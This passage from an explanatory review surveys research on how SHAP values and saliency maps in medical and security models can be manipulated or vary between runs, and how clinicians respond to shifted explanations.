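Choosing values from real misclassified samples also hid the attack. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi treated the expression values as a signal and compared its frequency spectrum before and after the attack, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the cancer data, the SHAP-guided attack scored about 0.9, and random values in random genes scored about 0.004. This score measures statistical resemblance, not biological plausibility. Altering hundreds of genes is also a much larger change than mistyping a glucose reading. The researchers did not measure how the attack changed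 the explanations.

*From Accuracy to Vulnerability* (2025) also tested only predictions, using a neural network that classified breast tumours from measurements of cell nuclei in a public dataset of 569 patients. A single gradient step on every input cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 53%. Calling every tumour benign would have been right for about 63% of the patients in that dataset. The result confirms that a model on tabular medical data can fail badly under attack, but clinicians can't use it to judge the explanations they rely on.

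### Chest X-rays with the prediction held fixed

The medical studies that held the prediction fixed used images. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2021) warned in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* that an attacker could tamper with the explanations of chest X-ray models. In their fuller study, *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, they tested seven methods, none of them SHAP, that produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to the model.

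Zhang and colleagues used 191,229 frontal X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. They trained two neural networks to detect five findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and kept 202 images for testing. They then altered each test image so that its saliency map would highlight a square in the top right corner, while the prediction stayed the same.

The networks' area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination, was 0.88 before and after the attack. Zhang and colleagues compared the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look, with 1 meaning identical. The new maps scored between 0.32 and 0.54 against the originals, and between 0.65 and 0.94 against the corner square. For most of the methods, then, the attack replaced the explanation almost completely with one the researchers had chosen in advance.

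An unchanged AUC doesn't show that individual predictions stayed the same, since halving every predicted risk would also leave it at 0.88. The attack did, however, include a term meant to keep each prediction unchanged, and in the example shown, the estimated probability of atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) stayed close to its original 58%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack in reverse, changing the prediction while preserving the map. In one X-ray, the estimated probability of atelectasis fell from 67% to 2%, though the map looked much the same. Across the test set, the AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05. This is worse than guessing because the attack flipped nearly every answer, so the networks ranked sick patients below healthy ones. The maps' similarity to the originals stayed between 0.76 and 0.88. Trusting a decision because its explanation looks normal is therefore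 dangerous for X-rays, as Wang and colleagues showed it is for time series.

A commercial prototype was less affected. The researchers had no access to its workings, so they created the altered images using three of their own networks, then tested them on the prototype. Its average AUC fell by 8.6%, while its saliency maps kept a similarity above 0.88. Attacks on medical models can evidently transfer to a system whose workings the attacker cannot see, but with a small fraction of their effect. Zhang and colleagues report this transfer only for the reverse attack, so it is not evidence that an outsider could manipulate the prototype's explanations.

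Two physicians then tried to pick out the altered X-ray in 270 pairs of original and altered images, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. A radiologist with 15 years' experience was correct in 121 pairs, and a colleague with two years' experience in 63. Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so the senior radiologist's result is consistent with chance. The junior physician's score is far too low for guessing, which suggests that this reader saw a difference but consistently took it for a mark of the original, unless undecided pairs counted as wrong. The results support the claim that doctors could not reliably identify the altered images, but not Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that experience may help doctors spot the changes.

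The study's own summary measure, prediction-saliency correlation, also needs careful interpretation and is weaker evidence than the similarity scores. It is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between how much the predictions change and how much the maps change. It never exceeded 0.13 in the attack that held predictions fixed. But if the predictions hardly vary, the maps have little to correlate with, so a low value is partly a result of the design.

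### Ten explanation methods on three kinds of image

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They used skin images with seven diagnoses, chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and retinal scans with four diagnoses. On each dataset they trained four convolutional networks and four transformers, a newer design. They tested eight explanation methods on the convolutional networks and two on the transformers, but SHAP was again not included.

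For each explanation method, the attack targeted 100 randomly chosen images and reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest in the original explanation. It could change each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255, and the predicted class had to stay the same. The predicted probability could change, so this is the looser of the two conditions for an explanation-level attack.

The table shows how similar the new explanations are to the old ones. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average, where each average is for one network on one dataset.

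| Explanation method | Type of network | Similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.62 to 0.93 |
| DeepLIFT | Convolutional | 0.38 to 0.86 |
| FinerCAM | Convolutional | 0.26 to 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | Convolutional | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Input × gradient | Convolutional | 0.23 to 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional | 0.33 to 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Convolutional | 0.23 to 0.54 |
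| Plain gradient | Convolutional | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| AttnLRP | Transformer | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| LibraGrad | Transformer | 0.27 to 0.59 |

Fragility varied widely. The attack hardly changed the AttnLRP explanations on retinal scans, which scored between 0.96 and 1.00, but AttnLRP scores fell as low as 0.53 on the X-rays of children. Fragility should therefore be reported for a specific method, network and set of data.

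A claim that an explanation method is robust also needs to name the attack used to test it. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image, was the steadiest method for convolutional networks in this study. In the CheXpert experiment it scored only 0.51 against the original maps, about the same as the other methods. Zhang and colleagues pulled the maps towards a fixed target, whereas Repetto and colleagues pushed importance away from the leading pixels. The two studies also used different data and networks. Doing well against one attack is therefore not a good enough reason to choose an explanation method.

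Repetto and colleagues also tested image changes that can occur without an attacker, including lower contrast, compression and speckle noise. Lowering the contrast of the skin images reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a convolutional network, only from 0.91 to 0.90. Its SmoothGrad explanations scored 0.62, the same as under the deliberate attack, while its Grad-CAM++ explanations scored 0.95, compared with 0.53 under attack. Lower contrast can therefore disturb some explanations as much as a deliberate attack does and leave others nearly intact. Compression and speckle noise cut the accuracy of the convolutional networks to between 0.72 and 0.83, so many of those explanations changed along with the prediction.

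The choice of measure also affected the ranking. Besides SSIM, the researchers used their own score, which compares small neighbourhoods of pixels so that two maps agree if they highlight nearly the same spot. For the skin images and ResNet50, plain gradients scored 0.29 and SmoothGrad 0.62 on SSIM, but 0.75 and 0.78 on the researchers' score. Patient records have no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, so if credit moves from lactate to the next column in the table, the clinician sees a different reason for the prediction.

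The methods most similar to SHAP in these experiments were integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, whose scores also have a fixed sum. Both methods' scores changed considerably in most of the tests, so the fixed sum evidently did little to keep them stable. However, Repetto and colleagues kept only the positive scores, which hides any shift into negative values. The image studies show that someone can replace a medical explanation without changing the model's prediction, but they did not measure how far SHAP values would move in a record with 22 inputs.

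### Tree models in computer security

The more detailed measurements of SHAP on tabular data come from outside medicine. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked random forests and XGBoost on four security datasets and explained the models' predictions with TreeSHAP. The ZOO attack, which fails against boosted trees, left XGBoost's robustness score on the phishing website dataset at 0.980, but the SHAP values still drifted.

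To describe the drift, Rajhans and Khawarev introduce an explainability stability index. They first take the average absolute change in the SHAP values, over all features and test records, at each attack strength *ε*. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is that average and *ε*<sub>max</sub> is the strongest attack, the index is

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

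The fraction inside the integral compares the drift at each attack strength with the drift at full strength. If drift grows in proportion to attack strength, the index is 0.5. If drift reaches its full-strength level at a very low attack strength, the index is close to 0. XGBoost's index of 0.111 on the phishing data means its drift, averaged over the range of attack strengths, was 89% of its drift at full strength.

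| Dataset | XGBoost robustness (ZOO) | XGBoost robustness (Square Attack) | XGBoost stability index (ZOO) | Random forest stability index (ZOO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| Network intrusion | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| Connected devices | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| Encrypted traffic | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

All the index values are far below 0.5, so most of the drift appeared under the weakest attacks. That fits the way explanations of tree models jump when an input crosses a cut-off. But the index divides drift by each model's own maximum, so it shows how drift grows with attack strength, not how large it gets. A model whose average drift rises evenly from 0 to 0.01 scores 0.5, the same as one whose drift rises evenly from 0 to 1. A model whose drift jumps straight to 0.01 and stays there scores close to 0, although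 its maximum drift is a hundredth of the second model's.

Under Square Attack on the encrypted-traffic data, XGBoost's SHAP values moved by 0.063 to 0.101 per feature, while the random forest's moved by 0.008 to 0.010. XGBoost still got the better index, 0.176 against 0.093, because its drift grew more gradually. Rajhans and Khawarev note this and advise reading the index together with the absolute drift.

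The absolute figures are also not directly comparable, because TreeSHAP explained XGBoost in log-odds and the forest in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in log-odds changes the probability by at most 0.025, and by less when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. On a common scale, the tenfold gap would shrink to roughly twofold at most, and it might disappear.

The ranking of the two model types is also unsettled. With ZOO, the forest had the better index on all four datasets, but when the researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the forest did better every time on only one dataset. On the connected-devices data, the difference was well within the noise.

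The lowest value in the table, 0.056, also suggests that the attacks may overstate drift. Rajhans and Khawarev tested ten attack strengths, starting from zero. If they computed the index by the same numerical rule as the robustness score, a model would get 0.056 if its SHAP values had already drifted fully at the first strength above zero, a change of 0.033 standard deviations. One possible cause is that many readings lie exactly on a cut-off, as whole numbers and yes/no fields can, so any change moves them across it. Realistic limits would rule out fractional changes to such fields, which might remove some of this drift.

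The study supports a narrower claim than its headline. It shows that an attack that almost never changes the predicted class can change a tree model's SHAP values, and a team that tests only the predictions would miss it. The average change per feature does not show whether the top feature changed, so it is unclear whether an analyst would have noticed. The predicted probabilities may also have moved without crossing the threshold.

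In a related security study, *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, the leading SHAP features of a network traffic model were flow volumes, data rates and connection counts. After an attack called DeepFool, many of these dropped in the ranking, and descriptions of connection states and addresses replaced them. DeepFool looks for the smallest input change that alters the predicted class, so this evidence, like Karikari's, shows the explanation changing together with the prediction.

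### The least-tested combination

For a hospital that shows SHAP values next to a risk score, the relevant test uses tabular patient data, measures SHAP values, holds the risk estimate nearly constant and permits only changes that could occur in a real record. The studies meet different combinations of these conditions.

| Study | Tabular patient data | SHAP values measured | Prediction held fixed | Limits on the change |
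|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karikari | Yes | Yes | No | Clinical plausibility |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Hard to see |
| Repetto and colleagues | No | No | Class only | 2 steps in 255 per pixel |
| Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi | Gene expression | No | No | Resemblance to real samples |
| Rajhans and Khawarev | No | Yes | No | Same allowance for every feature |

No row in the table has all four features. Two other studies come close. *Explainability in action* measured SHAP on tabular healthcare models, but it used small random noise, which it distinguishes from clinically realistic change. Käsbohrer and colleagues generated plausible neighbouring records, but chose ones with a different prediction. The combination with the least evidence is an explanation-level attack on SHAP in a tabular clinical model, with realistic limits on the input changes.

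The missing experiment would not be hard to run. For each test patient, researchers would search the permitted changes to the record for one that changes the top SHAP feature but keeps the log-odds within a small tolerance of the original value. They would then report the share of patients for whom such a change exists among those searched.

In the diabetes model, if glucose can move by up to 0.2 standard deviations and BMI by up to 0.1, an attacker can shift their SHAP values by up to 0.08 each in opposite directions without changing the log-odds. This can reverse the order of glucose and BMI for any patient whose two SHAP values are less than 0.16 apart, which is about 11% of patients if the two readings are independent and normally distributed. A real model with more inputs has more near-ties between SHAP values and more ways to offset a change in one input, but the limits on how far inputs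 can move may also be tighter.

Karikari attempted targeted manipulation of the explanations after adding defences to the models, and found it highly difficult. Karikari considers this consistent with the idea that plausibility limits leave an attacker little room. However, the defences may explain some or all of the difficulty, and separating their effect from that of the plausibility limits would require attacking the undefended models.

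## Changing SHAP values without changing the patient record

A patient's SHAP values depend on the model and the background data as well as on the record. Changing the model or the background data, or rerunning the software with a different random seed, can change which feature ranks highest for the same record. A shift that follows an edit to a glucose reading is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the SHAP values vary when the record stays the same.

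### A different reference group

In the diabetes example, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's reading and the background mean. Raising the mean therefore has the same effect on the SHAP value as lowering the reading. The table shows one patient's SHAP values calculated against three reference groups. The patient has glucose at 1.0, BMI at 0.9, age at 0.2 and a risk of 53%.

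| Reference group | Mean glucose, BMI, age | Base log-odds | Glucose | BMI | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 0, 0, 0 | −1.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Slightly leaner, with slightly higher glucose | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | −1.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Patients at a diabetes clinic | 1.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

When the clinic patients are used as the background, all three attributions change and two become negative. Glucose was the main reason for a high risk in the first row, but it now appears to lower the risk, because the patient's value of 1.0 is below the clinic's average. Both explanations are correct. The first compares the patient with the original background, and the second with people who mostly have high blood sugar already. A waterfall plot would show that the starting risk is now 51% instead of 18%, but a ranked list would not show this change.

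The effect of the second group is harder to notice because the base value stays the same, even though BMI now ranks first. This group's mean glucose is only 3 mg/dL higher than the original group's, and its mean BMI is 0.7 points lower. Changes of the same size in the patient's own readings also reversed the ranking.

Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, used this dependence to attack SHAP. Their genetic algorithm manipulates SHAP by perturbing tabular data. It works with any type of model, and they tested it on healthcare and finance tasks. In an earlier paper, *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) used a genetic algorithm to attack partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Each candidate in their search is a whole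 dataset. The algorithm adds random noise to the values, exchanges columns between candidates, and keeps the datasets that bring the plot closest to the attacker's target. With a faster, gradient-based version, they reshaped the plots for age in neural networks trained on heart-disease data, without altering anyone's age. The more complex networks were easier to manipulate.

Adding noise to each column separately can push a patient's diastolic pressure above the systolic. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) criticises the genetic attack on SHAP for ignoring such links between features, which can produce unrealistic data, and for not keeping the altered background data close to the original. In the paper's experiments, statistical tests consistently detected the attack.

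Their own attack uses only real records but selects them in a biased way. This is possible because SHAP calculations rarely use all the available data. Several explainers in the standard software randomly draw 100 background records if they receive more than 100.

In their scenario, a company has to convince an auditor that its model does not rely on a sensitive feature such as gender, although men and women receive different scores. The auditor averages the SHAP values of one group, using the other group as the background, so that the values sum to the gap between the groups' average scores. The company chooses which background records to send, and gives each record *z*<sub>j</sub> a weight *ω*<sub>j</sub> by solving

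$$\min_{\omega}\;\; \beta \sum_j \omega_j\, \hat\Phi_s(z_j) \;+\; \lambda\, W(\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{B}_\omega)$$

$\hat\Phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's average attribution when *z*<sub>j</sub> is the only background record, and *β* is the sign of the feature's original attribution. The sum is therefore small when records that make the feature look unimportant get more weight. *W* measures the difference between the model's predictions on the weighted and original backgrounds, and *λ* sets how much that difference counts. The company then draws its sample according to the weights.

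Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on four datasets, with samples of 200. The attacks reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on criminal-justice and bank-marketing data. On income data and US community crime data, the median reduction was about 50%, although the best attack on each also achieved 90%. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

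Those tests compared only the model's predictions, because the auditor had no other information about the full dataset. A hospital with access to all its own records could compare the readings too, but that might not help against a small shift. In the second row of the diabetes table, the means move by 0.1 standard deviations, well within chance variation for a sample of 200. None of the four datasets was medical, and the attack targeted a group average, but the diabetes table shows that a biased background can also reorder one patient's list.

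### A model that treats artificial records differently

A developer can also leave the background data alone and alter the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that most records SHAP feeds to a model are hybrids of two people. They built a classifier with two parts:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

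The first part, *f*, decides only by race or gender, and the second, *ψ*, by one or two harmless features. A random forest trained to tell real records from hybrids selects which part to use. Real people mostly get the discriminatory decision from *f*, while many of the outputs that SHAP averages come from *ψ*.

It can be easy to tell real patient records from the artificial ones SHAP creates. Suppose a record stores weight, height and BMI. If SHAP keeps the patient's weight but fills in another person's height and BMI, the BMI will usually no longer match the weight and height. A model could identify the record as artificial just by checking whether these three values agree.

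With one harmless feature, the altered classifier pushed the sensitive feature out of first place for 84% of people in criminal-justice data, 85% of loan applicants and all the communities in a crime dataset. With two harmless features, this fell to 67% for the criminal-justice data and 71% for the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute the drop to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out.

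The disguise also changed some decisions on real records. The new classifier agreed with the original on 91% of the criminal-justice cases, 80% of the loans and 75% of the communities. The two can disagree only when the forest misclassifies a real record as a hybrid, and even then they may agree by chance, so the forest must have misclassified at least a quarter of the communities. A hospital that compared the model's decisions with patients' outcomes might notice errors on that scale.

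Conditional removal should resist this attack because it fills in values from patients who resemble the one being explained. If the patient's weight and height are kept, the BMI filled in must match them. The hybrids then look like real records, so the model sends them to *f*, and SHAP shows what *f* does.

Another experiment by Slack and colleagues supports the argument, although they did not test conditional removal. They repeated the attack with forests of varying accuracy. When a forest could not tell hybrids from real records, race again ranked first in SHAP's explanations. The explanations began to change once the forest's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, reached about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate forest. The protection from conditional removal therefore depends on how realistic the filled-in values are, and realistic values are hard to produce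 when few patients resemble the one in question.

Conditional removal can also obscure a model's behaviour. A model that decided only by ethnicity might appear to rely partly on postcode, because the two are correlated. Conditional removal is not a proven defence against a biased background either. Laberge and colleagues designed their attack for marginal removal and left the conditional version to future work.

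### Shuffled scores

A company that hosts someone else's model can alter the scores after the model produces them. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, wrap the model in a program that sorts the scores for a batch of people and swaps some of those scores according to a protected feature, such as sex. The program needs no training data. In the harshest version, one group receives all the highest scores. In the mildest, the program swaps two neighbouring scores whenever a woman ranks just above a man.

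Exact Shapley values do not reflect the exchange because they are calculated from averages. Shuffling scores within a batch leaves the batch's average unchanged, so sex gets a SHAP value of zero. Suppose a woman with a diabetes risk of 53% ranks just above a man with 52%, and the program exchanges their scores. A reader who added her exact SHAP values to the baseline would still get 53%, but the screen would show 52%.

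Some software instead makes the values add up to the score on the screen, and then the discrepancy has to go to one of the features. For a linear model with independent features, Yuan and Dasgupta show that all of it goes to the protected feature:

$$\phi_{\text{protected}} = f'(x) - f(x)$$

Here *f* is the original score and *f′* the shuffled one. Small exchanges therefore leave only small traces.

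They tried combinations of these attacks on a diabetes dataset with 520 patient records, applying one method to the top half of the ranking and another, or none, to the bottom half. They then imagined an auditor who rejects any model in which a protected feature ranks among the top ten or has an attribution above 0.05. The only combination that failed this audit gave one sex all the best scores in the top half and favoured the same sex at random in the bottom half.

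In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) used the same Bangladeshi dataset to test gentler attacks. One attack goes down the ranking, swaps neighbours of different sexes with a set probability, and repeats this several times. With a probability of 25% and ten rounds, the gap between men and women in a logistic regression's favourable classifications fell from 0.47 to −0.01. They report that the SHAP value for sex was effectively zero after the attacks.

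An auditor who checked only that gap and the SHAP values would have approved the model, but other fairness measures got worse and would have given reason to object. The gap in true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model finds) went from 0.09 to −0.13, and the average gap across true and false positive rates went from 0.03 to −0.26.

Shuffling also differs from an explanation-level attack because each exchange gives two patients each other's predicted risk. It requires a batch of patients, so it wouldn't work on a bedside calculator that scores one person at a time, unless the program stores data from earlier patients.

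### Variation with no attacker

Choosing background patients at random can shift SHAP values much as these attacks do. If the software draws 100 background patients, the mean of each standardised feature will typically be off by about 0.1. For the diabetes patient, BMI then outranks glucose in about 24% of draws, assuming the two features are independent, while the predicted risk stays at exactly 53%. The repeat readings discussed earlier, which varied by 0.1 standard deviations, also reversed the order 24% of the time, because errors in the mean and changes in the reading enter the formula in the same way. With 1,000 background patients, BMI outranks glucose in about 1% of draws.

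Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how SHAP values vary with the background data, using 44,918 intensive-care admissions, in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a small neural network to predict in-hospital death from 21 variables, then computed SHAP values for 13,476 patients using 100 random backgrounds of each size. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 patients, the variance of the SHAP values fell by a factor of 11 for systolic pressure and 7 for lactate.

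The overall ranking of the variables still varied, even though it combined the SHAP values of all 13,476 patients. Yuan and colleagues compared rankings using a score from machine translation that measures how often neighbouring items stay together in the same order, where 1 means complete agreement. The average score was 0.43 with 100 background patients and 0.64 with 1,000. Agreement was lowest in the middle of the ranking, but even the top quarter scored only 0.66 with 1,000 background patients.

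Clinicians see feature rankings for individual patients, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how often the top feature in such rankings changes. The researchers kept the trained model and each record fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with a new random background of 100 records. The table gives the results for an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network.

| Dataset | Features | Records explained | Top feature changed at least once in five runs | Two runs gave different top features |
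|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 11% | 6% |
| German loans | 16 | 198 | 8% | 4% |
| Heart rhythm disorders | 278 | 84 | 55% | 36% |
| American consumer credit | 10 | 9,000 | 68% | 43% |

On the diabetes data, nine of the 79 patients received more than one top feature. This number may be low partly because the dataset is small. The software drew each background sample of 100 from only 313 training patients, so two samples shared about 32 people on average. On the heart-rhythm data, the software limited each explanation to ten of the 278 features, and two runs often included different sets of ten, which probably added to the disagreement. The consumer-credit result shows that even a short list of features can be unstable. The researchers suggest that many of the attributions there were small and close together, so small changes could reorder them.

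Even confident predictions could have unstable explanations. For one loan applicant, the model predicted a 94% probability of bad credit, but the top three features in one run were all different from those in another.

The KernelSHAP runs also sampled different subsets of features, and the experiment could not fully separate the effect of this sampling from that of the background data. More background data reduced the variation overall, though not at every step. On the consumer-credit data, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and 19% with 1,600. Conditional removal reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. In a separate test on the diabetes data, the FT-Transformer's top feature changed at least once for 10% of patients under conditional removal and 14% under marginal removal.

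Stable results can still be far from the values that the full background data would give. Replacing the background data with the centres of clusters of similar records, a common shortcut, made repeated runs agree much more closely. But for a decision tree on the consumer-credit data, the resulting top three differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. The Sepsis ImmunoScore gets repeatable results by using a fixed random seed. A clinician who reruns it on the same record will see the same list, but can't tell from this whether another seed would have put a different reading first.

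Retraining the model can also change a patient's SHAP values. Suppose a retrained diabetes model has weights of 0.76 for glucose and 0.85 for BMI, instead of 0.80 for both, and the same base value. The patient's SHAP values become 0.76 for glucose and 0.765 for BMI, so BMI ranks first, but the predicted risk is still 53%. In a logistic regression fitted to a few hundred patients, a change of 0.05 in a weight is well within the margin of error.

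*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested a milder form of retraining, using the same data with a different random seed. This generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the diabetes and German loan data, but redrawing the background changed them more on the two larger datasets. A hospital that trains a model on a few hundred of its own patients should therefore expect some lists to change after an update, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

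### Noise and plausible nearby cases

Readings also vary by chance, and random noise gives a rough idea of the effect. In a test on data from 1,100 cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, with random noise and missing features, the sets of selected features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78. If the sets were the same size, they shared about seven in eight features. The average rank correlation was 0.86. These figures describe typical disturbances in genomic data, so a deliberate search could find much larger shifts.

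Käsbohrer and colleagues looked for plausible nearby cases instead of adding noise. They generated counterfactuals with a program called DiCE and pooled the results from several random seeds to avoid depending on a single run. After removing duplicates, they kept the cases nearest to each record and measured how far each feature's SHAP value moved in log-odds. They applied the procedure to logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model, on four datasets used in fairness research.

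In this design, the original record and its neighbours share the same background data, so a redrawn background cannot cause the shift in SHAP values. Using only neighbours that keep the original prediction would also remove the part of the shift that necessarily follows from a changed prediction.

### Judging an attack against a rerun

The diabetes patient shows why an attack's effect should be compared with the variation between runs. Exchanging the glucose and BMI readings moves the gap between their SHAP values from 0.08 to −0.08, a change of 0.16. With 100 background patients, the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the attack moves it by 1.4 standard deviations. With 1,000 background patients, the same attack moves it by 4.5 standard deviations. The attack is equally effective in both cases, but with 100 background patients the original order was partly due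 to chance, so a clinician had little reason to rely on it.

The same reasoning applies to results for a whole dataset. If two ordinary runs give different top features for 6% of patients, an attack that changes the top feature for 8% adds little to that ordinary variation, but one that changes it for 60% reveals a real weakness. On the consumer-credit data, where ordinary runs differed 43% of the time, a 60% rate would be weaker evidence.

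Only some of the attack studies made such a comparison. In a demanding one, Laberge and colleagues drew random backgrounds for as long as their own method, biased sampling, took to run (30 to 180 seconds) and kept the draw that best hid the sensitive feature. Biased sampling still reduced the feature's attribution more on all four datasets. Patel's age-banding experiment also compared its results with reruns.

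Yuan and Dasgupta included a version of their attack that mixed the scores at random and favoured neither group. On university admissions data, SHAP still gave the protected feature a significant attribution, so a value above zero was not by itself a sign of bias. Slack and colleagues repeated their attack with 5 and 15 background clusters instead of 10 and found it equally effective, but they measured its success against the original classifier, not against reruns. Khan and Khan compared their method with earlier shuffling attacks but did not report how much the attribution for sex varies from run to run.

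The effect of an attack on the patient record should be compared with how much SHAP values vary without one, and the source of that variation depends on the software. TreeSHAP, which Rajhans and Khawarev used, gives the same values every time for a fixed model and background, so the relevant variation comes from retraining the model or choosing other background patients. For Karikari's diabetes forest, the right comparison is how often an unaltered patient's top feature changes after either step.

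## How clinicians respond to explanations that are wrong

Clinicians use the hospital models described so far as advice and make the decisions themselves, so a shifted SHAP value can harm a patient only if a clinician reads the explanation, believes it and acts on it.

### From a shifted attribution to harm

A clinician who opens an alert may first check whether the top feature makes sense for the patient. If it does, they are more likely to accept the prediction, and may order a test, start a treatment or try to correct the named factor. If it doesn't, they may dismiss the alert. Which feature ranks first won't change what clinicians do if they ignore the explanation or examine every flagged patient anyway.

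Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert when the estimated risk is above 50%. The model is linear in log-odds, with a base value of −1.5. A woman has been on a surgical ward for nine days since a hip operation. A nurse counts her breathing and pulse, and a colleague counts them again ten minutes later.

| Feature | First reading | First SHAP value | Second reading | Second SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
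| Respiratory rate | 24 per minute | 0.60 | 23 per minute | 0.50 |
| Length of stay | 9 days | 0.55 | 9 days | 0.55 |
| Heart rate | 96 per minute | 0.30 | 100 per minute | 0.40 |
| Temperature | 37.9 °C | 0.20 | 37.9 °C | 0.20 |

In both cases, the SHAP values add up to 1.65, so the risk is 54% and the alert goes off. But length of stay has replaced respiratory rate as the top feature, although the SHAP value for length of stay did not change.

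Suppose first that the woman does have sepsis and the doctor sees the second set of readings. Length of stay makes little sense to the doctor as a sign of infection, since half the ward has been there for a week. The doctor dismisses the alert as a false alarm, and the woman gets antibiotics hours late. If fast breathing had been listed first, the doctor would probably have gone to examine her.

Now suppose the patient has the same readings but no sepsis. A blood clot in her lung is speeding up her breathing and heart rate, and the alert is wrong. This time the doctor sees the explanation for the first set of readings, which ranks fast breathing at the top. Fast breathing is a well-known sign of sepsis, so the doctor accepts the alert and starts antibiotics instead of ordering the scan that would find the clot. If the explanation had ranked length of stay at the top, the doctor might have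 doubted the alert and looked for another cause.

The same change in ranking is therefore harmful when the alert is right and useful when it is wrong, even though both lists are faithful to the model. A doctor could also try to treat a feature on the list, for example by prescribing a drug to slow the heart. This would be risky even if the SHAP values were perfectly stable, because SHAP values do not identify causes.

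The number of correct alerts lost in this way depends on a difference between two dismissal rates. Let *s* be the share of correct alerts that get a new top feature, *d*<sub>0</sub> the share of these that clinicians would dismiss with the original explanation, and *d*<sub>1</sub> the share they would dismiss with the shifted one. Among *N* correct alerts, the extra dismissals are

$$N \, s \, (d_1 - d_0)$$

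Tests on models and data can estimate *s*. Estimating *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub> takes experiments with clinicians.

### Reading the list

Clinicians can read SHAP values when the display is clear. To test the Sepsis ImmunoScore's interface, Watson and colleagues gave 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians eight assessments each, based on real cases. The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values to the one without.

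*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, about patients with the nerve disease ALS, however, concluded that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough unless they also received a spoken explanation. The two results are compatible if a little instruction is enough for clinicians to understand SHAP values. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the clinicians who were confused by the axis labels understood the chart after a brief explanation.

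Reading the list correctly does not protect doctors from being misled when it shifts. A doctor may correctly understand that length of stay contributed most to the woman's score, but a second pulse count would have put a different factor at the top. If anything, a shifted list has more influence on people who can read it.

### Judging whether the reason makes sense

Clinicians tend to compare an explanation with what they expected. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many of the cardiovascular staff felt that the SHAP values agreed with their experience. One staff member would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most, and approved because the chart ranked it first. Such agreement is reassuring, but a familiar feature can also rank first when the prediction is wrong.

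Interviews with Australian intensive care clinicians suggest that an unfamiliar reason may do less harm than the sepsis example implies. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). They showed each participant alerts for two patients, and two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind each alert. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

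The disagreement did not worry the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then work out what was wrong with the patient. A doctor with that attitude would have gone to see the woman with sepsis whatever was first on the list.

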